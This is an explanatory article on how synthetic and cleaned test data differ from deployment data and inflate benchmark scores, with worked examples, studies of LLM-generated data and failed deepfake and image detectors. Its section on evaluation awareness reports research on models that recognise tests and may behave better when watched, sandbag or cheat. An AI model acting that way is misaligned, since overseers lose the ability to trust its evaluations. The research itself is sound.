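# When synthetic test data differ from real deployment data: how benchmark scores mislead, and how to check and repair them

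## What a test score claims about real use

Developers usually test an AI system before they release it. They run it on inputs whose correct answers they know and report the share it gets right as a score. Strictly, the score describes performance on those inputs. Most readers want to know how the system will perform once people use it, and how well the score predicts this depends on how the test inputs relate to the inputs in real use.

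*Synthetic data* are test cases generated by rules, a simulator or a generative model. *Idealised data* are real cases that someone has selected, cleaned or rewritten, making them tidier than the cases that occur in use. *Deployment data* are the inputs a system receives in actual use, at the frequencies with which they occur.

Suppose a shop builds an assistant to read customers' messages and settle their refund requests. If the developers ask a language model to write a thousand customer messages, they have synthetic data. If they take messages from last year's archive, drop the unreadable ones and correct the spelling, they have idealised data. Deployment data consist of the messages customers send after launch, in the proportions they send them. A test set that contains every kind of message customers send can still misrepresent deployment if the proportions are wrong.

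People often idealise data for good reasons. The makers of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark in computer vision, collected pictures from web search engines, had at least ten paid workers label each one, and threw out labels on which the workers disagreed. This helped keep the labels accurate, but Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that it may also have biased the sample. Pictures that people found hard to name were presumably the most likely to be dropped.

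### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the probabilities of inputs and correct answers in the test and those in deployment. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The test and the stream of real use each have a joint probability p(x, y), which is how often input x turns up with correct answer y, and there are two ways to factor it:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

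Here p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer, given the input x. The usual name for a shift depends on which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out these names in this notation.

In an *input shift* (usually called covariate shift), p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the generated messages are full sentences while customers type fragments on their phones, but the phrasing does not affect the refund they are due.

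In a *class-frequency shift* (label shift), the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, suppose one in ten messages deserves a refusal in the test and four in ten do in real use, but the messages that deserve refusal look the same in both.

In a *labelling shift* (concept shift), p(y | x) changes. If the shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen, a message about a three-week-old kettle that earned a refund in the test should now get a refusal. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which the threshold for counting a case as positive moves and some former positives become negatives.

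Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) observe in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that real shifts tend to mix these changes. Each change needs its own remedy, so it helps to know how much of a drop in performance each one caused.

### The refund assistant in numbers

Suppose some of the shop's requests are complete, some lack information that the assistant needs, and some raise several issues at once. The language model that wrote the test messages produced mostly complete ones. Real customers send a smaller share of complete requests, and their messages of each kind are also harder to handle than the test messages of that kind.

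| Kind of request | Share of synthetic test | Success on synthetic test | Share in real use | Success in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 95% | 40% | 92% |
| Incomplete | 15% | 80% | 35% | 65% |
| Several issues at once | 5% | 70% | 25% | 50% |

An overall score is a weighted sum: multiply each kind's success rate s by its share w, and add up.

Synthetic: 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 91.5%

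Real: 0.40 × 92 + 0.35 × 65 + 0.25 × 50 = 72.05%

The fall is 19.45 points. To split it, calculate a score that nobody observed, with the real shares and the synthetic success rates: 0.40 × 95 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 = 83.5%. The step from 91.5 to 83.5 changes only the mix of requests and costs 8.0 points. The step from 83.5 to 72.05 changes only the success rates and costs 11.45. Of those 11.45 points the complete requests account for 1.2, the incomplete ones for 5.25 and those with several issues for 5.0. In symbols, with a prime for real use:

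Σ w·s − Σ w′·s′ = Σ (w − w′)·s + Σ w′·(s − s′)

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from the same two steps when they diagnose why a model does worse in a new setting, but they warn against stopping at the average. A model that predicts hospital readmissions might score 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. That difference looks harmless, but the model could do much worse for some group of patients. The refund assistant's score also drops unevenly, by three points on complete requests and twenty on those with several issues.

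The split depends on the order in which the changes are applied. If the success rates change first and the mix second, harder cases account for 5.65 points of the drop and the mix for 13.8, instead of eight. This happens because the kinds of cases that became more common are also the kinds on which success fell most, and whichever change comes second includes that joint effect. Anyone who publishes such a figure should therefore give the order.

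The split also depends on how the cases are grouped. Cai and colleagues show that the method works for any grouping, but the within-group part includes every difference the grouping doesn't capture, so the 11.45 points don't measure labelling shift. For example, real customers with incomplete requests may leave out both the order number and the date, while the generated ones leave out only one. That would be an input shift within a single kind of request, and if the developers counted such messages separately, part of the 11.45 points would move to the mix. A kind of request that occurs only in real use has no synthetic success rate, so Cai and colleagues compare the two settings only on cases common to both and account for the rest separately.

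Reweighting, which recalculates the synthetic score with the real shares, lowers the shop's estimate only to 83.5%. To measure the remaining 11.45-point drop, the shop needs test messages as hard as the ones customers write.

### Validity, and which kind

Despite a gap of almost twenty points, the synthetic test can still support some conclusions. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference, so it is a property of conclusions, not of tests or methods. A *threat to validity* is a specific reason why an inference may be partly or completely wrong. Distribution shift threatens the inference that the assistant will settle 91.5% of customers' requests, but not the inference that it settles about 91.5% of requests of the sort this generator writes.

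Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the idea to machine learning with the formula M ∧ A → I, which means that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The further the inference goes beyond the test data, the more assumptions it needs, and one false assumption can invalidate it.

*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained. Donald Campbell, who introduced the term in 1957, asked which populations, settings and variables an effect generalises to. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the intended ability. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to cues that people around him gave unknowingly, so his correct answers were not evidence that he could do arithmetic. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) see a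 similar unsupported inference when people take scores on graduate-level exam questions as proof of general reasoning.

The two can fail separately. If the shop's scoring program gives credit for a courteous reply but never checks the amount refunded, the test lacks construct validity, and using real messages would not fix that. If the program checks every amount correctly but runs only on generated messages, it measures the right thing, but not on the messages the shop really receives. The use of these terms varies. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses construct validity as the umbrella term and includes under it "predictive" validity, which is whether a score predicts performance in deployment.

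The term *ecological validity* causes more confusion. Many researchers use it to mean that a study resembles the real world. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined it, meant the correlation between a cue that reaches an observer and what the cue signals. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of judging a person's age from a cue such as grey hair. The ecological validity of grey hair is how strongly it correlates with age. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how later writers confused this with Brunswik's idea of *representative design*, in which researchers sample the situations for an experiment from those to which they want to generalise. Even Shadish and colleagues say the term originally meant this sampling method.

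Representative design is what matters for test sets. *Keep it real* recounts Brunswik's complaint that psychologists sampled people to generalise to a population, but generally did not sample their stimuli and tasks that way. A developer who asks a language model for a thousand refund requests has not sampled real situations either. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to specify the context they care about instead of calling for "more ecologically valid" experiments. This is also good advice for anyone who describes a test set as realistic.

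### Four claims that a score may have to support

The most ambitious claim is that the assistant will settle 91.5% of requests in use, which is a claim about the *absolute level* of performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough to treat a test score as an estimate of expected performance. The test cases must be independent of the model, so that nobody trained on them, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. A synthetic test can meet all three and still mislead, because its cases come from the generator's distribution rather than from real use. With a thousand generated messages, the usual 95% margin around 91.5% is about 1.7 points either way. With ten thousand, the margin would shrink to about half a point, but the score would still be 19 points too high for real use.

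A more modest claim is that a test ranks several systems in the right order, which can remain true even when a shift in the data makes the scores themselves wrong. In a well-known 2019 study, Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet by following the original collection procedure. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in 2026 Salaudeen and Hardt took six learning algorithms that had brought progress on ImageNet, trained them on a different image collection, and found similar gains. The size of a lead is less dependable than the order. When other researchers rescored ImageNet models against expert labels that allowed several correct answers per picture, the gains from model to model shrank. All of this work compares one set of photographs with another, so it gives only weak support for assuming that a ranking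 on generated messages will hold on customers' own messages.

A change in the mix of requests can by itself reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a rival assistant succeeds on 93%, 84% and 76% of the three kinds of synthetic request. It scores 90.8% on the synthetic mix, below the shop's assistant at 91.5%. On the real mix, with every success rate unchanged, the rival scores 85.6% and the shop's assistant 83.5%. If the shop's assistant had led on all three kinds, no change of mix could have put it behind, though harder cases within each kind still might. Rank agreement, the degree to which synthetic and real tests put the same systems in the same order, should therefore be measured for the task at hand.

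In daily work, developers mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the old one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, accepts that a benchmark can be useful for detecting a meaningful change even when it is unfit as a broad label of capability. If an update helps on every kind of request, the synthetic score will rise, and performance in use will quite likely rise too. The score can mislead when an update helps on some requests and hurts on others. For example, an update that raises the score on complete requests by two points and lowers it on incomplete ones by four raises the synthetic score by 1.0 point. If the gains and losses are the same on real messages, where incomplete requests are more common, the update lowers performance in use by 0.6 points. Tuning each version against the same generated messages also makes the test less independent of the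 model, and some of the gains may come from handling that one generator better. A one-point rise on a thousand messages may also be due to chance, yet *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the work covered in a review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A good average score is weakest as evidence about the *rate of a rare failure*. Suppose the assistant pays the same refund twice in one of every 500 messages that raise several issues, and never otherwise. That is one double payment in 10,000 requests on the synthetic mix and one in 2,000 on the real mix, five times as many. Neither rate changes the overall score by as much as a tenth of a point. A synthetic test of a thousand messages contains only fifty with several issues, so it has about a 90% chance of finding no double payments at all. Generating more messages would help only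 if the generator writes the combination of issues that triggers the fault.

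## How synthetic and cleaned test data come to differ from real inputs

People who build a test set have to obtain inputs, discard unusable ones, decide how many of each class to keep, attach correct answers, and set up the records and files the system will consult. Each step can make the test differ from real use, and most of these differences raise the score by making the test easier.

| Cause | Kind of shift | Usual effect on the score |
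|---|---|---|
| The generator favours typical cases | Input shift | Raises it |
| Requests state everything needed | Input shift | Raises it |
| Filters discard unclear or malformed cases | Input shift, sometimes class-frequency shift too | Raises it |
| Every class has equally many cases | Class-frequency shift | Raises precision on rare classes; accuracy can go either way |
| The generator supplies the correct answers | Labelling shift | Raises it for systems that share the generator's errors, lowers it for others |
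| History, files and system state are missing | Input shift, or labelling shift if the answer depends on them | Usually raises it |
| The makers pick hard cases on purpose | Input shift | Lowers it |
| The inputs look like a test | Input shift that changes the model's behaviour | Either |

### Generators that favour typical cases

A language model writes by picking likely continuations of the text so far. If the shop's developers ask one for a customer message, it will usually write a kind that is common in its training data, and if they ask a thousand times, they will get many versions of that kind. The test then has too many ordinary messages and too few odd ones, which tends to raise scores because most systems do better on ordinary cases.

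Social scientists have measured this loss of variety closely, because some of them hope to use language models in place of survey respondents. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, built a benchmark named SSDataBench that compares generated respondents with the real ones in seven surveys. Four of the surveys follow the same people over the years and three question people once. The benchmark covers five kinds of pattern:

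- the distribution of a single variable
- the association between two variables
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables
- the distribution of sequences of life events
- the association between those sequences and people's other characteristics

The 15 language models in the study tended to reduce the variety of real people to a few simplified types. A real survey will include, for example, someone who left school at sixteen and became rich, and someone who divorced at fifty and went back to university. Data built from types contain too few such people, even when the average income is right. The result applies to prompts that give little detail about each person. Xie and colleagues have preliminary evidence that training a model on data from the field helps.

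A model given accurate summary statistics can still generate data that differ from the real data. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, researchers gave three models summary statistics about real patients with hip fractures and had them generate patient records. All three came within 0.2 years of the real average age of 85.6. They did less well on the Barthel Index, a score of how independently a patient manages daily activities. On admission, the real patients averaged 15.9, with a standard deviation of 26.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's patients averaged 4.9, with a standard deviation of 11.7, so too few of them arrived fairly independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came much closer, at 14.4 and 25.1. The generated data also differed substantially from the real records in the correlations between variables, which the prompts had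 not supplied. The study covers only one hospital dataset and one set of prompts, so it can't be used to rank the models.

A prompt that describes the kind of person to imitate can add its own distortion. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) examined simulated people defined by a fixed demographic profile. Members of the same group were more alike than real members are, and the groups differed more from each other than real groups do. If the shop's developers ask for messages "from an elderly customer", they may get a hundred polite, confused letters and hardly any curt ones.

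Synthetic text also differs from real text in its wording. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared posts by nine open-weight models with real users' posts on three social media platforms. Researchers could still tell the two apart after trying several ways of tuning the models to sound human. This shows that the inputs differ, but a system might still handle both styles equally well.

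A dataset can also look realistic without being valid. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate the responses from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They then checked whether simulations that better matched the statistical properties of the human answers also gave better estimates of the treatment's effect. The correlation was weak, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimates worse. Similarly, generated test messages could match real ones in length, tone and topic but still lead a test builder to the wrong conclusion about which assistant is better.

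### Two benchmarks rewritten by a language model

Unlike those studies, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, measured how synthetic data affect the scores of the systems being tested. They had a language model write new versions of two human-written reading-comprehension benchmarks under the same rules, then compared how well other models did on the original and new versions.

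CondaQA tests reasoning about negation. Each question is about something that a Wikipedia passage says did not happen or is not true, and the benchmark repeats the question with edited versions of the passage, such as one in which the negation applies to something else. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how many more yards one touchdown covered than another. A model can sometimes get a single question right by a shortcut, so both benchmarks also come with sets of slightly different examples that a model should answer consistently.

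The generator was the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo. The instructions given to human writers worked poorly as prompts. For CondaQA, at most a quarter of the resulting questions were valid, meaning that they followed the benchmark's rules. Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts, had the model produce eight questions per passage, and used further model calls to filter them. One author checked the results by hand. In final samples of at least 100, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. The share of valid edits ranged from 65.0% for adding a reasoning step to a DROP question to 98.2% for removing the negation from a CondaQA passage.

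Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and generated items in random order and often preferred the generated ones. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the original ones. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the rules more strictly.

The difficulty comparison used only generated items that an author had found valid and on which at least two of three human annotators gave the same answer. Five models were then tested on both versions. The CondaQA figures below are accuracy on unedited passages, and the DROP figures measure overlap with the correct answer.

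| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 0.4 to 14.3 points on CondaQA and by 16.6 to 24.1 on DROP. The DROP gap probably overstates the effect, because the human questions there were an unusually hard sample, taken from those for which people had also written harder variants. When Gill and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the full human test, it scored 83.1, almost the same as its 84.8 on the generated ones. This comparison is also imperfect because the passages differ, but it suggests that much of the 23-point gap came from the choice of human questions.

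CondaQA gives the cleaner evidence, but that evidence comes from only 59 generated questions with unedited passages. With so few questions, the 95% margin of error around a score of 80% is about ten points either way. On the stricter measure, which requires correct answers for all four versions of a passage, Llama did worse on the generated set, scoring 36.4% compared with 51.2%.

The ranking on CondaQA changed too. GPT-4o went from last on the human questions to first on the generated ones. When the researchers put each passage in a separate chat, Qwen went from last to first instead, so chance probably caused some of the change. On DROP, the five models kept the same order despite the large difference in scores.

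One pair of questions suggests why the generated version is easier. A CondaQA passage describes a southern pole star that lies more than one degree from the pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human writer asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night, which requires both facts to answer. The model asked whether navigators could rely on it under cloudy or light-polluted skies, which can be answered from the star's faintness alone. Human questions were also longer, averaging 27 words against 18. Gill and colleagues suspect that their prompts, which divided the writing into small steps, both raised validity and lowered difficulty.

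Both human-written versions are benchmarks designed to be challenging, so the study doesn't measure how much either one differs from the questions people ask in real use. Newer generators may also write harder questions.

### Complete requests and clean cases

A generated request tends to contain everything needed to answer it. For example, a model writing a refund request needs the order number, purchase date and fault to work out the correct refund, so it is likely to put them all in the message. A real customer often doesn't know which of these details the shop requires and may leave some out. A user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, can have the same problem in every turn of a conversation.

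Filtering can strengthen this tendency. The last filter that Gill and colleagues added for DROP removed questions that readers could not answer from the passage alone, and in a trial sample of 16 it raised validity from 75% to 100%. The filter suited DROP, which is meant to test reasoning over a given passage. The same filter on refund requests would delete the incomplete messages, which make up 35% of the shop's real traffic. The synthetic score would rise, but the test would no longer show the developers whether the assistant asks for a missing order number or invents one.

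Other filters, like the agreement rules for ImageNet and for the new CondaQA and DROP questions, remove cases that people find hard to judge, but customers still send such messages after launch. If one real message in ten is unclear, and the assistant correctly handles half of those and 90% of the rest, its real success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, but it would score 90% on a test without the unclear messages.

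Filtering out blurred photographs or truncated files also makes test data differ from real inputs. If one class is harder to recognise than another, the filter makes that class rarer too. For example, keeping only clear pictures of phone screens will remove more hairline cracks than shattered glass, and perhaps more cracked screens than intact ones, which would change the class frequencies as well as the inputs.

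Cleaning can even change an input's correct answer. If a customer types "its now working" and an editor mistakes "now" for a misspelt "not", the correction turns a report that something works into a complaint.

### Balanced classes

Test builders often include equally many cases of each class, because a test with very few positive cases measures performance on them poorly. This makes one common measure misleading. *Precision* is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common positive cases are. If π is the share of positive cases, s the sensitivity (the share of positive cases that the detector catches) and f the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases on which it raises an alarm), then

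precision = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

Take a detector of fraudulent refund claims with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, and run it on 10,000 claims.

| Share of fraudulent claims | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 94.95% |

The detector's error rates on honest and fraudulent claims are the same in every row. On the balanced test, about one alarm in nineteen is false. When 1% of claims are fraudulent, more than five in six alarms are false, so staff who act on them will mostly accuse honest customers. A developer who watched only accuracy would miss this problem, because accuracy rises slightly from top to bottom. It rises because the detector does better on honest claims than on fraudulent ones, and honest claims make up a larger share of each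 successive row.

To keep a precision of 94.7% at the 1% rate with the same sensitivity, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one honest claim in 2,000. A balanced test of 1,000 claims has only 500 honest ones, too few to show whether the detector's false-positive rate is that low.

If only the class frequencies differ, developers can simply measure s and f on the balanced test and put the real π into the formula. This fails if the negative cases in the test are also easier than those in use. Developers who need 500 honest claims may pick obvious ones, while real traffic includes honest customers with strange stories. When 1% of claims are fraudulent, precision falls to 8.3% if the false-positive rate in use is 10% instead of 5%.

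### Answers fixed by the generator

When a language model writes both the questions and the reference answers, the test partly measures agreement with that model. Suppose the model gets one answer in ten wrong. An assistant that is always right scores 90%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the model scores 100%. These labelling errors can rank a worse assistant above a better one even if the questions are perfectly realistic.

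Models from the same family as the generator are the most likely to share its mistakes. Gill and colleagues cite earlier work by Maheshwari and others in which models got inflated scores on tasks they had generated. To guard against this, Gill and colleagues had people answer the generated questions and included several models from other developers in the comparison. The generator, GPT-4-Turbo, gained less from the generated CondaQA questions than GPT-4o, o3-mini or Qwen did, and its gain on DROP was in the middle of the range. A model's advantage on its own questions therefore doesn't explain why the generated versions were easier. The results don't show how large that advantage would have been if GPT-4-Turbo had also written the answers.

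Rules can cause the same problem. If a program generates refund requests and works out the correct answers from a written 30-day policy, it will mark a refund on day 31 as an error. If the shop's staff usually allow a few days' grace, an assistant that copies them loses marks for doing what the shop wants.

### Missing history, files and system state

Real requests come with context that a test made of one message and one tidy record leaves out. For example, the customer may have written twice before, the order record may list an old address, and the payment system may have timed out during the last refund. Omitting this context usually raises the score, because there is less conflicting information to reconcile and there are no system failures to handle. It can also lower the score by removing information needed for an answer. A message like "Same problem as last time" is easy to answer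 only when the earlier conversation is available.

The type of shift depends on what the input x includes. If x includes the order record and the earlier messages, there is an input shift, because the test never contains such untidy combinations of records and messages. If x is only the message, there is also a labelling shift, because the same message can require different responses. For example, the correct response to "please refund my kettle" is a refund in a test where no order has already been refunded, but a refusal in the shop if a colleague refunded the kettle yesterday.

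Engineers who work with physical simulators have long called a version of this problem the *sim-to-real gap*. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) explains that simulators often leave out seemingly minor factors such as friction, air resistance, changes in light or sensor delays. The resulting data lack the noise and rare events of real operation, and adding artificial noise seldom reproduces the full complexity of a real environment. Liu and David discuss training data, but test data from the same simulator have the same omissions. A system trained and tested in one simulator could therefore score well by relying on conditions that don't exist outside it.

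### Hard cases chosen on purpose

Some test builders look for cases that systems fail. DROP, for instance, includes only questions that BiDAF, an older reading model, could not answer. Such a test is a sensible way to look for faults, and it leaves room for better systems to show progress. But hard cases are far more common in the test than in use, so the score underestimates everyday performance.

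Choosing cases by one system's failures also distorts comparisons with that system. Suppose the old and new versions of the refund assistant each fail independently on 10% of messages. If the developers build a test from messages that the old version got wrong, the old version scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although the two are equally good. The developers would need to also include messages that the new version gets wrong, or choose cases without looking at either version's answers.

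A generator instructed to write difficult cases can produce contorted messages that sound unnatural. Gill and colleagues note that other researchers have doubted whether questions written to defeat a model still sound natural. Averaging a low score on contorted messages with a high score on easy ones won't produce an estimate of how the model performs on real customers' messages.

### Inputs that look like a test

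The causes above change how hard the cases are or which answers count as correct. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested, can change a score even when both stay the same. Suppose a real customer and a "Jane Doe" with order number 12345 send otherwise identical refund requests. The requests are equally hard and have the same correct answer. If the model takes the placeholder name as a sign of a test and checks the refund policy more carefully, it will do better on the test than with real customers.

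This is formally an input shift, because the placeholder names occur in one setting and not the other. But reweighting the kinds of request can't correct it if every synthetic request contains such names. The effect also depends on the model, so two equally capable models could get different scores on the same artificial-looking test.

A model that recognizes a test may score higher or lower as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several possibilities. The model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or behave badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or use its knowledge that the task is a test to cheat.

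This can happen only if the model can recognise a test, and current models often can. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions per transcript about whether it came from a test. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a more test-like rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, regardless of how many transcripts of each kind there are. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of three companies' model families.

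These figures come from models that were asked directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's own traffic. About three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a model would have scored somewhat higher just by classifying long coding sessions as real.

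Li and colleagues also found that the style of an AI's replies is a cue to whether a conversation comes from real use. They had six models write replies for real-use conversations and then rate how much one another's transcripts resembled real use. Which model had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, and all six judges rated one Claude model's transcripts the most like real use. The cue remained after they regenerated the last several messages with another model, which complicates testing that replays real traffic.

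Developers sometimes look for evaluation awareness by searching a model's output for remarks about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) suggests that this may not be enough. The study used six open-weight models, whose internal activations researchers can inspect. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and calculated the average difference in each model's activations. They then used this difference to sort new prompts into real conversations and benchmark questions. Every model gave an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. When another model graded the outputs for signs of awareness, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed none, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did. Models may detect a test without mentioning it. The signal may also partly reflect subject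 and wording, since the benchmark questions and the real conversations came from different datasets.

Recognising a test affects a model's score only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and others on the *compliance gap*, the difference in how often a model complies with requests when it believes its outputs are being observed and when it believes they aren't. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and others that models which stated their awareness behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues point to several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or removed a model's internal signal that it was being tested. These experiments show that the signal can affect behaviour,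 but not how often it does in an ordinary evaluation.

The risk is probably greater when testing whether a model behaves safely than when testing whether it calculates refunds correctly, because *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

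## Diagnostic models and detectors that failed outside their test data

Each system in the table below scored well in its first tests and much worse on later data. Only some of those first tests used synthetic cases; the others used real cases that came from a few places or were poorly labeled.

| System | First test data | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors | Recordings and pictures, many of them faked by researchers for the purpose | Mostly synthetic |
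| Detectors of AI-generated images | Pictures made with known generators, alongside real ones | Synthetic fakes, real counterparts |
| Software-vulnerability detectors | Code from open-source projects, labelled by an automatic rule | Real but curated |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Hospital records from three health systems | Real, from few sites |

### Deepfake detectors on material from social media

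A deepfake is a recording or picture that someone has made or altered with AI. A test set of deepfakes can still count as real data if its makers collected fakes that were already circulating. Most makers instead took real footage, often single scenes with few body poses, and altered it themselves with a limited set of manipulation techniques.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They ran nine open-source detectors on it and compared the results with those on each detector's original test data. They then retrained the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the other 40%. The table gives each detector's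 AUROC for separating fakes from genuine items.

| Detector | Medium | Original test data | Material from 2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| StyleFlow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | Audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD | Image | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
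| DistilDIRE | Image | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their figures for the three video detectors average about 41%. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector whose score falls by half, from 1.0 to 0.5, is no better than guessing at telling fakes from genuine items.

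*F1*, another common measure and the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, would have hidden one of these failures. UFD's F1 rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, while its AUROC fell sharply. UFD had labelled almost every image as fake, so it caught nearly all the fakes. Because most images in the collection were fake, that was enough to produce a fairly high F1.

The detectors probably did worse because the fakes had changed. GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, and retraining cut that gap to 5.4%. Detectors also did poorly on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, because most are designed for videos that are either entirely fake or entirely real. The retrained audio detectors were 17.94% less accurate on clips with background music, which deepfake makers often add. The audio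 detectors recovered after retraining, which suggests that they had mostly lacked suitable examples. The image detectors recovered much less, perhaps because there were so few images to train on.

Some of the fall has other explanations. People tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than most online material. It represents what a fact-checker sees better than what a platform scanning every upload sees. The labels also favour commercial audio detectors, because when a recording's source didn't settle whether it was fake, the team called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Among commercial products, the best audio detector reached 89% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best image detector and 78% for the best video detector.

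The age of the test data matters as well as their origin. The earlier datasets were both synthetic and old, and a synthetic dataset made in 2024 with the tools popular at the time might have given a useful warning. Chandra and colleagues didn't test this, but they do recommend making better synthetic datasets, because real-world fakes are too expensive to collect and label in the numbers that training requires.

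### Image detectors on new generators and new subjects

Newer results on still images help to separate these causes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to establish where pictures and videos come from, and compiles tests of detectors that look for traces of AI generation. The test sets include pictures that researchers generated for testing, so these results compare one partly synthetic test with another.

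SAFE, a 2025 detector of AI-generated images, was about 96% accurate on each of three standard benchmarks. In a separate test, its accuracy averaged 88.4% on images from 13 generators that were new to it and 58.6% on images with new subject matter. In the same two conditions, CoDA (2026) scored 91.0% and 77.7%, and AIGI-Holmes (2025) scored 91.8% and 73.6%. All three were fairly accurate on new generators but much less accurate on new subject matter.

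Jia and colleagues suggest that a detector can use content as a shortcut. If most of the fakes in its training set are portraits and most of the genuine pictures are landscapes, it can score well by recognising portraits. A detector may also learn to tell file formats apart if the fakes it was trained on were saved in one format and the photographs in another. This is a form of leakage, in which the test data contain a clue to the answer that won't be there in use. Testing the detector on a new set with the same clue would not reveal the problem.

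A third change is re-digitisation, such as photographing a picture on a screen. DRCT, a detector from 2024, scored 89.6% on a dataset that includes re-digitised pictures but 64.3% on those pictures alone. GramNet, an older detector, scored slightly higher on them than on the full dataset, so the effect depends on which traces a detector uses.

Because the size of the fall varies so much with the kind of change, Jia and colleagues propose judging a detector by its weakest relevant environment:

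R_rob(f) = max over e of R_e(f)

Here e is an environment (a combination of generator, subject matter, processing and capture method), and R_e(f) is the expected error of detector f in that environment. SAFE averages 73.5% over the two conditions above but scores 58.6% under this rule. The rule covers only environments that someone thought to include in the test.

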